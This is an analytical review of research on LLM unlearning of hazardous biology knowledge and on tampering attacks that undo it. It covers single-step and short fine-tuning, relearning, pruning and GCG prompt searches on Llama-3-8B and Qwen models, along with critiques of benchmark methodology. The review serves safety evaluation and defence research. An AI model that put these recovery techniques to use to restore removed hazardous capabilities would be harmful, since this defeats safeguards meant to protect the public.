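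Some of the differences are too small to rank the methods reliably. An accuracy near 65% on this test has a standard error of about 1.3 points, or about 3 percentage points of recovered share. The recovered shares for RMU+LAT, K-FADE, RepNoise and RR are between 84% and 91%, so their order could easily change on another set of questions. RMU's lead of 7 accuracy points over the closest usable methods is harder to attribute to chance.

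Even so, RMU's 70% is probably too low. It is the most that Che and colleagues' six tampering attacks achieved. They did not run direction ablation, which in 2024 recovered all of the accuracy that RMU had removed from Zephyr-7B.

### Two models that could no longer write

Judged only by recovered share, TAR did much better than the other methods. Its worst-case accuracy was 36%, while every other model reached at least 57%. But its MT-Bench score had fallen from 0.78 to 0.12, and GradDiff's had fallen to 0.13. The lowest possible score is 0.1, according to the page where Che and colleagues released their models. They also read the two models' outputs and confirmed that both often struggled to produce fluent text.

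The multiple-choice tests alone would have largely hidden this damage. TAR still scored 54% on MMLU and GradDiff 52%, far above the 25% expected from guessing. Without MT-Bench, and with MMLU and AGIEval weighted equally, the unlearning scores would have been 0.77 for GradDiff, 0.71 for TAR and 0.78 for RMU+LAT, so the two broken models would have looked competitive.

The damage makes both models' results hard to interpret. GradDiff regained 93% of its lost accuracy under tampering, so the model still held nearly all the knowledge it was supposed to have lost, even though it could barely put a sentence together. TAR regained only a small share, which could mean that the method resists attacks or that the model was too damaged for a short attack to repair. Che and colleagues call TAR's robustness "unremarkable" for this reason, and they cite concurrent work that undid similar defences.

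Che and colleagues trained the models themselves, with settings they had tuned. Other settings might have kept more of the model's fluency but weakened the unlearning, so neither result shows that the method must fail this way. However, they also included TAR's public model among the 65, so the search for a good TAR checkpoint was not limited to their own training run.

The figures for TAR also conflict slightly. The results table lists a worst-case gain of 8 points, but according to the discussion of fine-tuning, one of the nine runs gained more than 10. A 10-point gain would raise the recovered share to 24%, which would still be the lowest by a wide margin.

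### Nine fine-tuning runs, one of them a single step

The three fine-tuning attacks consist of nine runs with different budgets. In the table, "forget" and "retain" refer to WMDP's two collections of biology papers. The batch size is the number of texts the model processes before each weight update, and the learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights.

| Run | Texts | Examples | Batch size | Times through the data | Learning rate | Steps |
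|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-1 | forget | 400 | 16 | 2 | 0.00002 | 25 |
| Full-2 | forget | 64 | 8 | 2 | 0.00002 | 16 |
| Full-3 | retain | 64 | 64 | 2 | 0.00005 | 2 |
| Full-4 | retain | 64 | 64 | 1 | 0.00005 | 1 |
| LoRA-1 | forget | 400 | 8 | 1 | 0.00005 | 50 |
| LoRA-2 | retain | 400 | 8 | 1 | 0.00005 | 50 |
| LoRA-3 | forget | 64 | 8 | 2 | 0.0001 | 16 |
| LoRA-4 | retain | 64 | 8 | 2 | 0.0001 | 16 |
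| Benign-1 | WikiText | 400 | 8 | 1 | 0.00005 | 50 |

The most striking run, Full-4, averages the gradient over 64 general biology papers, each cut to at most 512 tokens, and updates the weights once. That update raised WMDP-Bio accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Twenty-five points is about 300 questions, far more than one update on 64 harmless passages could teach. So these six methods had left much of the knowledge in the weights, and one small update was enough to make it usable again.

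TAR was one of the two exceptions. Only one of the nine runs raised TAR's score by more than 10 points. For every method that kept its utility, at least one attack regained more than 30 points.

The study's main claim is that fine-tuning can undo unlearning within 16 steps, and the text gives 16 steps and 128 examples as the maximum for all the runs. But four of the nine runs listed in the appendix exceed both limits, with 400 examples and 25 or 50 steps. One of them, Full-1, is listed with 25 steps, although two passes through 400 examples in batches of 16 take 50. The 128 figure may come from counting 64 examples twice, since several runs make two passes through their data.

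The text of the July 2025 revision still gives limits of 16 steps and 128 examples. The longer runs may be left over from an earlier stage of the project. A workshop version of the study by Che, Casper and colleagues, *Model Manipulation Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Unlearning*, states that unlearning "can easily be undone within 50 steps of LoRA fine-tuning".

This doesn't affect the single-step finding, because Full-4 is well inside the stated limits, but it makes the worst-case column of the results table less certain. That column gives the result of the best tampering attack on each model without naming the run, so some of those recoveries may have taken 50 steps and 400 examples. Even that is a small amount of training for an attacker who has the weights, but readers can't use the worst-case figures to compare methods at exactly 16 steps.

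### What the attacks cost

Che and colleagues also measured how much computation each attack took by counting forward and backward passes. A forward pass runs text through the model to get its output. A backward pass then calculates how the output would change if the weights or inputs changed, giving the attacker gradients.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 5,120–25,600 | 10–50 |
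| AutoPrompt | 2,560–12,800 | 10–50 |
| PAIR | 1,920 | 0 |
| BEAST | 630 | 0 |
| Human prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding or latent perturbation (each) | 600 | 600 |
| Wanda pruning | 224 | 0 |
| Each type of fine-tuning | 1–16 | 1–16 |

By this count, the strongest attacks also needed the least compute, apart from the hand-written prompt, which took only its writers' time. GCG needed hundreds of times as many forward passes as the longest fine-tuning run in the table and recovered much less.

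The comparison somewhat understates how much computing fine-tuning needs. Its figures match the number of update steps, but each step processes a batch of 8 to 64 texts. The figures also leave out the runs of 25 and 50 steps. Counting each text separately gives between 64 and 800 forward passes for the nine runs, and the same number of backward passes. Che and colleagues warn that the number of passes is an imperfect measure of computing, because the attacks used texts of different lengths. Still, 800 passes in each direction is well below GCG's minimum of 5,120.

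GCG and AutoPrompt had more forward passes than any other attack, so a smaller computing budget does not explain the low recovery under prompts. Like the other prompt attacks, they could also be tuned on real test questions, but they lacked access to the inside of the model.

### Fine-tuning as a ceiling for prompt attacks

Che and colleagues argue that a company should run fine-tuning attacks even if it serves its model only over the internet, where users can't edit the weights, because these attacks give a cautious estimate of what prompts could achieve. For each of the 65 models, they compared the better of two fine-tuning attacks, LoRA and full-parameter, with the best of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning did as well or better on 64 models.

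Results like this one have a practical use, according to Casper (2025) in *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*. If fine-tuning brings out a harmful ability at least as well as any other known attack, a model that withstands a short round of fine-tuning should withstand prompts too. A developer could offer resistance to fine-tuning as evidence that a closed model is safe to release.

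The argument depends on the prompt attacks being strong. For GCG and AutoPrompt, Che and colleagues generally report the average over several versions of the attack, some of which reused strings optimised against a different model, whereas an attacker would use the best version. The 65 models also amount to far fewer than 65 independent trials, because 64 of them come from eight training runs. The early checkpoints may have had little hidden knowledge for any attack to find.

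The team ran a harder test with a prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. Only a minority of the team, those who worked with the institute, knew the method. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models, so it was an upper bound on the attack's success less often than it was for the other attacks.

Che and colleagues found a clearer exception in a parallel experiment, where they ran versions of the eleven attacks on nine Llama-3-8B models that had not undergone unlearning. Eight of these models had been trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to beat the five prompt attacks, but it did not tend to beat Cascade, a proprietary attack that works over several turns of conversation. The prompt attacks on the unlearned models all used a single turn, so the 64-of-65 result does not cover multi-turn attacks.

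### How much each extra attack adds

Principal components are combinations of the attacks that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. Three of them explain 89% of the variation in attack success, so the eleven attacks exploit related weaknesses. However, the first component separates the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks from the rest.

Success rates are most strongly correlated among the prompt attacks, at 0.78 to 0.97 across the 65 models, so a model that resists one prompt attack will usually resist the others. Testing a model against five prompt attacks is therefore less thorough than it may appear. Correlations among the tampering attacks, and between tampering and prompt attacks, vary more and are generally weaker.

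Adversarial fine-tuning is less useful to an evaluator who wants to predict how much a prompt attack would recover, rather than find an upper limit, because it recovers so much from models that prompts hardly affect. Pruning, benign fine-tuning, and the embedding and latent perturbations track the success of prompts more closely. Pruning and benign fine-tuning also kept a clear correlation with the institute's attack.

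Che and colleagues tested whether tampering attacks add information beyond what prompt attacks already reveal. They fitted regressions that predict the success of the worst prompt attack on a model from the results of a few other attacks, holding out all the models from one unlearning method at a time. With four attacks as predictors, allowing tampering attacks among them raised the correlation between predicted and actual success from 0.77 to 0.83. Predictions of the average prompt attack's success did not consistently improve. Tampering attacks are therefore useful mainly for estimating the worst case, which is also the figure that matters for comparing unlearning methods.

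Predictions were weaker for another biology test, the UK AI Security Institute's own evaluation of hazardous biology ability. Models' scores on it correlated with their WMDP-Bio scores at 0.64. Che and colleagues removed the part of the institute's scores that WMDP-Bio accuracy could predict, then checked whether the success of tampering on WMDP-Bio could predict the remainder. The relationship was weak for most attacks, with pruning and benign fine-tuning again the exceptions. The rise in a model's WMDP-Bio score under attack is therefore only a rough guide to how much ability the attack would restore on other questions about the same subject.

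### One base model and 64 public ones

All of these results come from versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and Che and colleagues acknowledge that other models may behave differently. Using one base model makes the comparison fairer because every method has the same starting point. But the results don't show whether RMU would still lose less than RR, or ELM would still lose everything, on a larger model or one trained differently. The eight checkpoints per method don't answer this either, since they differ only in how far the unlearning had gone.

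Che and colleagues published their 64 trained models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, with the full results for each. Other researchers can therefore try further attacks on the same weights, such as direction ablation, quantization or a longer round of fine-tuning, and compare the results with those of the original eleven.

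## Which method families resist which kinds of fine-tuning?

Che and colleagues did not test NPO, the method most resistant to four of the five attacks in the 2024 suite. Their only fine-tuning on unrelated text used WikiText, which the models had already seen as the retain set. Fan and colleagues filled both gaps with a comparison of twelve methods, posted in October 2025 and then revised for the WSDM 2027 conference. They also started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with biosecurity texts as the forget set and WikiText as the retain set.

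| Family | Ordinary methods | Tamper-hardened variants |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence-driven | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO | NPO+SAM, NPO+IRM |
| Representation | RMU, RR | RMU+LAT, TAR |
| Rejection | ELM, DPO, IDK+AP | none |

Six of these also appear in Che and colleagues' comparison. IDK+AP, from *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, trains the model to refuse forget-set questions. It also adds an "answer preservation" loss, which rewards normal answers over refusals on the retain set.

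Fan and colleagues also tallied how each method's source paper had tested it. They list attacks on the weights for only five of the twelve methods, and four of those five are the hardened variants.

They attacked each model in three ways. For in-domain relearning, they trained it for 100 steps on samples from the forget set, twice as many steps as the longest run in Che and colleagues' suite. For out-of-domain fine-tuning, they trained it for 250 steps on one of three standard datasets:

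- GSM8K contains school mathematics problems with written solutions.
- SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, which the model labels as positive or negative.
- MNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

At 32 examples per step, 250 steps cover 8,000 examples, slightly more than the GSM8K training set. The sample command in the released code, OPTML Group's *Unlearn-FullStack*, uses 16 per step, which would cover only 4,000. The third attack was enhanced GCG, from the 2024 suite, which automatically searches for a string to put before the question.

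The authors have a stake in some of the results because members of the team developed SimNPO, NPO+SAM and NPO+IRM. They took the relearning test from their own paper on NPO+SAM, and the unrelated fine-tuning test from *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025), which introduced NPO+IRM. Both variants were therefore tested against the kind of attack they were designed to resist. This matters less for the comparison between plain NPO and RMU, because other groups introduced both methods.

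### Picking a letter and writing an answer

Fan and colleagues use one WMDP question to show a limit of multiple-choice tests. The NPO and RMU models both pick option D, which is wrong and differs from the original model's choice, so both count as successes. When the models have to write an answer instead, both produce nonsense.

It may be acceptable for a model to answer hazardous questions with nonsense, as long as it can still write well on harmless tasks. RMU models can still write on these tasks, while NPO models have lost much of that ability. Fan and colleagues found that NPO unlearns by collapsing the logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token. A model with collapsed logits can still get a respectable score on MMLU, where it only has to pick a letter.

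The study used an entailment score to test written answers about the forgotten subject. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The unlearned model writes a free-form answer to each forget-set question, and a separate classifier judges whether it agrees factually with the reference answer. The score is in effect the share of answers that pass, so a lower score means better unlearning.

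If a harmless question asks when the World Health Organization was founded and the reference answer is "It was founded in 1948", then "The organization dates from 1948" would pass despite the different wording, and "It was founded in 1949" would fail. The prompt also contains a few worked examples in the desired style, so that a model doesn't fail just for answering in an unusual format.

Fan and colleagues use the original model's response as the reference and treat it as the correct answer. This is an approximation, because Che and colleagues found that the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered only 70% of WMDP-Bio questions correctly.

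Divergence-driven methods generally had the best entailment scores of the three families, and also did best on multiple choice. NPO and RMU could have the same multiple-choice accuracy but very different entailment scores. Rejection methods did worst as a family on multiple choice, but their entailment scores varied widely. Fan and colleagues describe DPO as the best rejection method on entailment, although their table gives IDK+AP a lower score.

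A low entailment score is ambiguous because gibberish, a polite refusal and a confident falsehood all fail the test. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) compares similar method families on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. It found that RMU models had consistently low rates of declining to answer WMDP-Bio questions, so a user would seldom learn from an RMU model's reply that the model no longer knows the subject.

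The entailment score should be paired with a measure of how useful the model's written answers are, for the same reason that WMDP-Bio accuracy should be paired with MMLU. Fan and colleagues used GSM8K, in which the model had to write out a solution, and IFEval, which checks whether it follows instructions such as a word limit. They compared these with the multiple-choice tests MMLU, MathQA and TruthfulQA.

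NPO and RMU did about equally well on the multiple-choice tests, but NPO did much worse on the written tests. TAR also fell well below RMU in writing, which fits the collapse in TAR's MT-Bench score that Che and colleagues reported. DPO stayed close to the original model. The written results contradict earlier papers that concluded from MMLU that DPO preserved utility no better than divergence-driven methods.

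*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) provides independent evidence that NPO can ruin a model's written work while leaving its multiple-choice performance largely intact. Its table for one learning rate includes these scores, in percent. CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test with five options per question, so guessing scores 20%. NPO+KL adds a penalty for drifting from the original model's outputs on retained data.

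| | Forget-set accuracy | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9 | 73.1 | 39.6 |
| NPO | 37.8 | 62.2 | 1.0 |
| NPO+KL | 64.3 | 64.9 | 1.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 19.3 | 0.0 |

The NPO+KL row is the strongest evidence that the damage to writing doesn't come only from thorough forgetting. That model had lost only 15 points on the forget set, so it had barely unlearned anything, but it could no longer solve the mathematics problems. Both NPO models remained far above chance on CommonsenseQA, so a study that measured utility only with tests of that kind would have missed most of the harm.

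For models that had not yet been attacked, Fan and colleagues ranked representation methods first, rejection methods second and divergence-driven methods last on effectiveness and utility combined. RMU, DPO and SimNPO were the best of their respective families.

### Relearning and unrelated fine-tuning

Both kinds of fine-tuning brought back forgotten knowledge. In-domain relearning generally brought back more, even though it ran for fewer steps, so Fan and colleagues treat it as the worst case.

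Among the methods without hardening, the divergence-driven ones (GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO) generally resisted relearning best, ahead of RMU, RR, ELM and DPO. After fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, however, NPO could be less robust than RMU, as measured by multiple-choice accuracy. DPO was the most robust rejection method against unrelated fine-tuning, but not consistently against relearning.

Fan and colleagues compare the two tests to the distinction in machine learning between resisting an adversary and coping with data unlike the training data. Someone who fine-tunes an unlearned model on biosecurity papers is probably trying to restore the removed knowledge, while someone who fine-tunes it to label film reviews may restore that knowledge by accident. A developer who worries only about accidents could reasonably prefer a different method from a developer who expects deliberate attacks.

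The relearning result agrees with the 2024 suite, where relearning on five forget-set examples recovered much less from NPO than from RMU. *RUBY* (2025), a benchmark with its own relearning data, also found that simple methods such as gradient ascent often matched or beat newer ones. Che and colleagues' results fit less well. Their best tampering attack recovered more from GradDiff than from RMU, while Fan and colleagues report the reverse order under relearning.

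*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* undid RMU, and so did fine-tuning on the ten "unrelated" examples in the 2024 suite. These results seem to conflict with the claim that RMU withstands unrelated fine-tuning, but the ten examples were general biology papers, which are much closer to the forgotten subject than film reviews are.

RMU isn't immune to unrelated data, however. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* reports an average gain in robustness of 23% over RMU across six fine-tuning tasks, which implies that at least some of them weakened RMU's unlearning. Subject may also be too crude a guide to which data is dangerous. Earlier researchers mostly attributed recovery after harmless fine-tuning to similarity of topic, but *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) points to syntax instead. If that is right, a dataset about an unrelated subject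 could still be dangerous when its sentences are structured like those in the forget set.

The two methods may fail differently because of how they are designed. RMU adds its noise when the model processes hazardous text. A problem about apples and oranges doesn't trigger the noise, so training on it should do little to change the weights that produce the noise. When the model is trained on a biosecurity paper, the noise makes it predict the next words badly, and the most direct way for training to reduce that error is to remove the noise.

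NPO changes layers throughout the model, whereas RMU changes only a few. NPO also damages writing on harmless subjects. Fine-tuning on almost any well-formed text can therefore push an NPO model back towards normal output, and some of the forgotten knowledge may return as well. This is a plausible reading of the results, but tracking which weights change during each kind of fine-tuning would test it better.

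The families are also small. RMU and RR are the only representation methods without hardening, so any claim about that family is based on just two methods.

### The same test on a larger model

To check whether the contrast between NPO and RMU was specific to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B, which comes from another developer and has nearly twice as many parameters. All scores in the table run from 0 to 1.

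| | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| **WMDP accuracy** | | |
| No attack | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| After in-domain relearning | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| After fine-tuning on GSM8K | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| After fine-tuning on SST-2 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| After fine-tuning on MNLI | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| **Written answers on WMDP** | | |
| Entailment score, no attack | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| **Utility, no attack** | | |
| MMLU | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| MathQA | 0.51 | 0.53 |
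| GSM8K | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| IFEval | 0.14 | 0.45 |

The ranking of the methods reverses again, and more clearly. Unrelated fine-tuning raised RMU's accuracy by at most 4 points and NPO's by 17 to 34, but relearning raised RMU's by 47 points and NPO's by 33.

NPO resists relearning here only in comparison with RMU. The table has no score for the original Qwen model, so we can't calculate exactly how much of the lost score relearning recovered. If the original scored 0.80, relearning would have recovered 75% of the loss for NPO and 98% for RMU. Chance variation in the questions can't explain the ten-point gap between their final scores, but anyone with the weights could recover most of the knowledge from either model.

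For NPO on Qwen, fine-tuning on MNLI, which has nothing to do with biology, raised accuracy to 0.70, about the same as in-domain relearning (0.69). This does not seem to be explained by practice at choosing between a few labels, which could help on a multiple-choice test. SST-2 also trains the model to choose a label, but it had the smallest effect of the three datasets. GSM8K trains the model to write out solutions, and it still raised accuracy by 24 points.

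Film reviews and school mathematics contain no hazardous biology, so the 17 to 34 points that the NPO model regained after fine-tuning on them must have come from knowledge or test-taking ability it already had.

NPO's lead under relearning came with a large loss of utility on GSM8K, where the NPO model solved none of the problems and the RMU model solved 90%. The two models were only two points apart on MathQA, where the model picks from a list of answers. A developer who checked only MMLU and MathQA would think the models were about equally useful and miss the NPO model's failure to work out answers itself.

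NPO damaged the model so severely that it is hard to conclude it removed more hazardous knowledge than RMU. As with TAR in Che and colleagues' suite, the model may have been too damaged for a short attack to repair. Testing the relearned models on GSM8K as well would help to settle this. If the NPO model were still poor at mathematics after relearning, its lower WMDP score would be weaker evidence that it had forgotten hazardous knowledge.

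The check covers one divergence-driven method and one representation method, so Fan and colleagues present it as a test of the architecture, not as evidence about all twelve methods.

### Resistance to a prompt search

Enhanced GCG searches for adversarial prompts without changing the weights, so a model that resists fine-tuning may not resist this attack. Fan and colleagues found that, among the methods without hardening, GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO generally resisted it better than representation methods did. They suggest this may be because these three methods damage the model's writing, and a model that can barely write is also hard to steer towards a hidden answer.

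Rejection methods gave the most varied results. ELM had almost no resistance, while the search recovered almost nothing from IDK+AP. ELM was also the most vulnerable to prompts in Che and colleagues' suite, which used different prompt attacks. This may be because ELM trains the model to imitate a novice, which doesn't require it to lose expert knowledge.

IDK+AP gained its resistance at the expense of utility, which fell much lower than with DPO, although both methods aim at the same behaviour. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the form of IDK+AP's loss. Its refusal term is a plain log-likelihood, which keeps pushing the model to make refusals more probable even when they are already very likely. DPO's loss depends on how strongly the model prefers the refusal to the true answer, relative to the original model, and its gradient weakens as that preference grows. Fan and colleagues also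 propose a version of IDK+AP that borrows from DPO to reduce the damage to utility.

The prompt results come from one search method, probably run with modest effort. The sample command in OPTML Group's code runs for at most 1,500 iterations, tunes the string on five questions and starts from a string made for an NPO model. Łucki and colleagues compared 24 strings, but only on the RMU model. If the published runs followed the sample command, a more patient attacker might do better, especially against the models that look strongest. Fan and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test worked examples in the prompt or attacks that adapt over several turns of conversation.

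They then found that the pattern of prompt results across the twelve methods matches in-domain relearning more closely than unrelated fine-tuning. They attribute this to relearning and the prompt search both using material from the forgotten subject and both being designed to find the worst case.

Che and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In their suite, the success of benign fine-tuning correlated more strongly with the success of prompt attacks than fine-tuning on biology papers did. Neither result is decisive, because the other study's twelve models are few for a correlation, especially when several are variants of NPO or RMU, and most of Che and colleagues' 65 models are checkpoints from the same few training runs. The studies also used different prompt attacks and different unrelated data. Evaluators can't yet rely on either kind of fine-tuning as a substitute for prompt attacks.

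### An average of ranks

Fan and colleagues combine the three kinds of attack into one overall ranking. For each method, they calculate how far each kind of attack raises the score above the unlearned model's. They rank the methods by this rise, smallest first, and average each method's three ranks. The hardened variants typically rank better, with RMU+LAT the main exception in the separate tests.

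Ranks don't show how large the differences are. If only the two Qwen models were ranked, NPO would come first for resisting relearning and RMU for resisting unrelated fine-tuning, so both would average 1.5. But unrelated fine-tuning raised NPO's accuracy by 25 points on average and RMU's by about 2, a gap of 23 points, while the gap under relearning was only 14. The tie also hides the most useful fact about the two models, that they are vulnerable to different kinds of fine-tuning.

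A small rise can also mean that unlearning had removed little. Suppose the original model scores 70%. One method lowers the score to 60%, and relearning brings it back to 70%, a rise of 10 points. Another lowers it to 25%, and relearning brings it to 45%, a rise of 20 points. The first method looks more robust when ranked by the rise, although relearning restored everything that method removed and only 44% of what the second removed. The recovered share, which divides the rise by the amount removed, would reverse the ranking. Ranking by the rise is most likely to overstate the robustness of rejection methods, since they were the least effective on multiple choice before any attack.

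The ranking also leaves out utility, so it doesn't penalize NPO for damaging the model's writing. It averages over the attacks, which hides each method's worst case.

Other benchmarks have similar problems. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) ranks eight methods on ten metrics and puts SimNPO first, but notes limitations in its ranking procedure, which it took from earlier work. Among divergence-driven methods, Fan and colleagues also consider SimNPO the best compromise between forgetting and utility.

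Anyone who wants to rank the twelve methods by recovered share instead will have to repeat some of the work. OPTML Group's *Unlearn-FullStack* contains the attack scripts but no results file. The group has also released models on Hugging Face, but the page for its NPO+IRM model, *NPO-ILU-WMDP-llama3-8b-instruct*, has no description or scores. The collection that includes this model lists eight items, although the study covers twelve methods.

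## Did fine-tuning restore old knowledge or teach it anew?

In-domain relearning can teach a model answers that unlearning had really removed. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to the early Harry Potter test by Lynch and colleagues, who retrained their model on text from the books. That text directly answers some questions a tester might ask, such as who Harry's friends are.

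Limiting the amount of fine-tuning partly answers this question, because neither the ten retain-set examples in the 2024 suite nor the single update in Che and colleagues' suite could have taught a model hundreds of answers. But there is no agreed number of steps after which fine-tuning counts as teaching knowledge rather than restoring it. Deeb and Roger point out that without a baseline, the speed of recovery can't show whether the knowledge was hidden or gone. Better controls restrict what the attacker trains on, or repeat the attack on a model that never knew the subject.

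### Training on some facts, testing on others

Deeb and Roger split the facts a model was made to unlearn into two sets, T and V. The attacker retrains the unlearned model on T, and the attack is scored only on questions about V. They chose facts so that knowing one doesn't help anyone guess another. For example, knowing the year Pac-Man came out doesn't help anyone guess the year Juan Carlos I became king of Spain. If accuracy on V rises, the answers must therefore have been in the weights already. The attack can work because a method that hides a whole subject probably hides T and V in the same way, so training that exposes T exposes V too.

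Retraining on T and measuring accuracy on V tests whether a method meets the paper's definition of removal, which is zero mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer. High accuracy on V rules out removal in this sense. Accuracy close to guessing is weaker evidence that the facts were removed, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on T would probably fail to recover the facts in V.

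Deeb and Roger used four datasets:

| Dataset | Facts | How the model learned them |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major 20th-century events | Pretraining |
| MMLU | General knowledge, in groups of subjects with little overlap | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | Biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Random birth years for invented people | Fine-tuning just before unlearning |

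WMDP had to be cut from 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions to 785 because some questions rely on the same fact, so an attacker who trained on one could learn the answer to another.

They applied three methods, mainly to Llama 3 8B: gradient difference (called GradDiff in the other studies), RMU, and random incorrect answer, which trains the model on sentences that state each wrong option as if it were true. They set each method's strength so that accuracy on retained knowledge fell by no more than 5%. Then they retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. They repeated this with a second selection of test questions and kept the learning rate that recovered the most.

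For pretrained knowledge, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. This rate is the accuracy after fine-tuning divided by the original model's accuracy, so it is higher than the share of lost accuracy that was recovered. For example, if the original model scored 65% and unlearning lowered that to 25%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 57% after fine-tuning, or about 80% of the lost accuracy recovered.

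Unlearning more aggressively made little difference. On Years, Deeb and Roger increased RMU's strength until accuracy on retained knowledge fell to 25%, and retraining still brought back most of the forgotten dates.

Retraining on hundreds of multiple-choice questions might also teach a model to guess better. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. A model that knew no biology could learn this strategy from T and use it on V. The strategy would help little on Years, where every option is a four-digit year, so the recovery there is the most convincing of the three.

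### Facts taught just before unlearning

On Random Birthdays, by contrast, the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and random incorrect answers, though it was still high for RMU. If the original model scored close to 100%, a rate below 35% means an accuracy of at most about 35% on a test where guessing scores 25%.

Deeb and Roger also retrained a Llama model that had never seen the birthdays. Its best score on V was 31.2%, and some of the excess over 25% probably comes from reporting the best of many settings. The two methods therefore left the model in nearly the same position as one that had never learned the birthdays.

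A second experiment suggests that the attack can recover facts learned in fine-tuning when they are known to still be in the model. Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays while keeping the second half of its layers fixed. They then used gradient difference to make the model unlearn them while keeping the first half fixed, so the layers that had learned the birthdays were unchanged. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%.

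Damage to the model could also explain low recovery. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little in relearning, while an RMU model regained 27 points. The 5% limit on lost MMLU accuracy makes this explanation less likely for Random Birthdays, but in other studies, tests of that kind missed most of the damage that NPO did to models' writing.

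The finding rests on one dataset. In an earlier version of that dataset, some names appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining did recover the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and the recovery largely disappeared for two of the three methods.

TOFU's facts are also taught by fine-tuning shortly before unlearning, so a method may survive relearning more easily there than on WMDP. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which later training can easily reverse. A failure on TOFU is therefore more informative than a success, because it means the method couldn't remove even recently taught facts.

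### Related text without the answers

Someone attacking a real model may have no list of forgotten facts to train on, but can find public text about the subject. Hu and colleagues tested whether training on such text is enough to recover the facts. They collected public articles related to 15 WMDP questions and had a GPT model write general background on the same topics. A language model then filtered out any passage that contained an answer.

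They fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on this text and had GPT-4 grade written answers to 70 WMDP questions from 1 to 10. For models that had been unlearned with LoRA, the average grades were:

| | After unlearning | After relearning | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.20 | 83% |
| GradDiff | 1.09 | 5.20 | 85% |
| NPO | 1.00 | 5.08 | 83% |

The original model's grade was 5.92. The shares are computed from these grades.

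Hu and colleagues also varied the fine-tuning text, using a model unlearned with gradient ascent that scored 24.7% on WMDP multiple-choice questions. Training on gibberish left it at 25.1%, so further training alone did not bring the knowledge back. Training on relevant background text raised the score to 47.8% in English and 43.8% in German. The German result makes it unlikely that the model was just picking up the wording of the test. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark whose relearning texts vary in relevance, also found more recovery when the text overlapped more with the forgotten material. However, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* attributes much of this pattern to similar sentence structure.

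The WMDP experiment depends on how well the filter worked, because Hu and colleagues had no model without the hazardous knowledge for comparison. They did have a comparison model for TOFU. They taught the small model Phi-1.5 about TOFU's authors, unlearned ten of them with gradient ascent, and retrained it on text that named only one book by each. Its success rate at producing the authors' other titles was 40% after 30 steps and fell to 20% after 60, as the model began to overfit. A Phi-1.5 model that had never learned about the authors scored 0% after the same training.

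A similar check used passages that Llama-2 had memorised from a Harry Potter novel. Fine-tuning on general facts about the characters helped the unlearned models reproduce the passages, but it brought a model that had not memorised the passages no closer to the real wording.

Retraining a model on text that omits an answer can still bring the answer back. Hu and colleagues showed this with a small example. They trained a model on lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" occurred repeatedly, unlearned the lists, and then retrained the model on excerpts that stopped at "Anthony", so it never saw "Mark" during retraining. As "Anthony" became more likely again, so did "Mark" after it, because unlearning had made both names unlikely but left the association between them intact. After 17 steps of retraining, the pair returned in every test if the original data had contained it seven times,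 in 23% of tests if three times, and in none if only once.

Random birth years have no such associations with one another, which may be another reason they were harder to recover than historical dates.

### When the test adds information

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that some attacks teach the model something. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the fictional authors in TOFU and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU, so it had no old knowledge of these authors to restore, but its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly.

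Feng and colleagues conclude that TOFU contains patterns that carry over from one author to another. Each author had ten questions, so some of the remaining questions may also have been about authors the model had just trained on. Either way, an unlearned model would get the same boost, and a tester without this control would count it as recovered knowledge.

Hu and colleagues got 0% from the same base model on the same invented authors. The two results are compatible because a model can often rule out some of the four options by following a pattern, but it can't work out an exact book title that way. Recovering free-form answers is therefore better evidence of old knowledge than the same rise on a multiple-choice test.

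Feng and colleagues extend the objection to prompt attacks. They calculate that a 100-token string can hold about 1,500 bits, while specifying the right option for 55% of WMDP-Bio's questions takes about 1,430 bits. This calculation shows only that the string has room for the answers. The search in the 2024 suite used six questions, so it had no access to the answers to the others.

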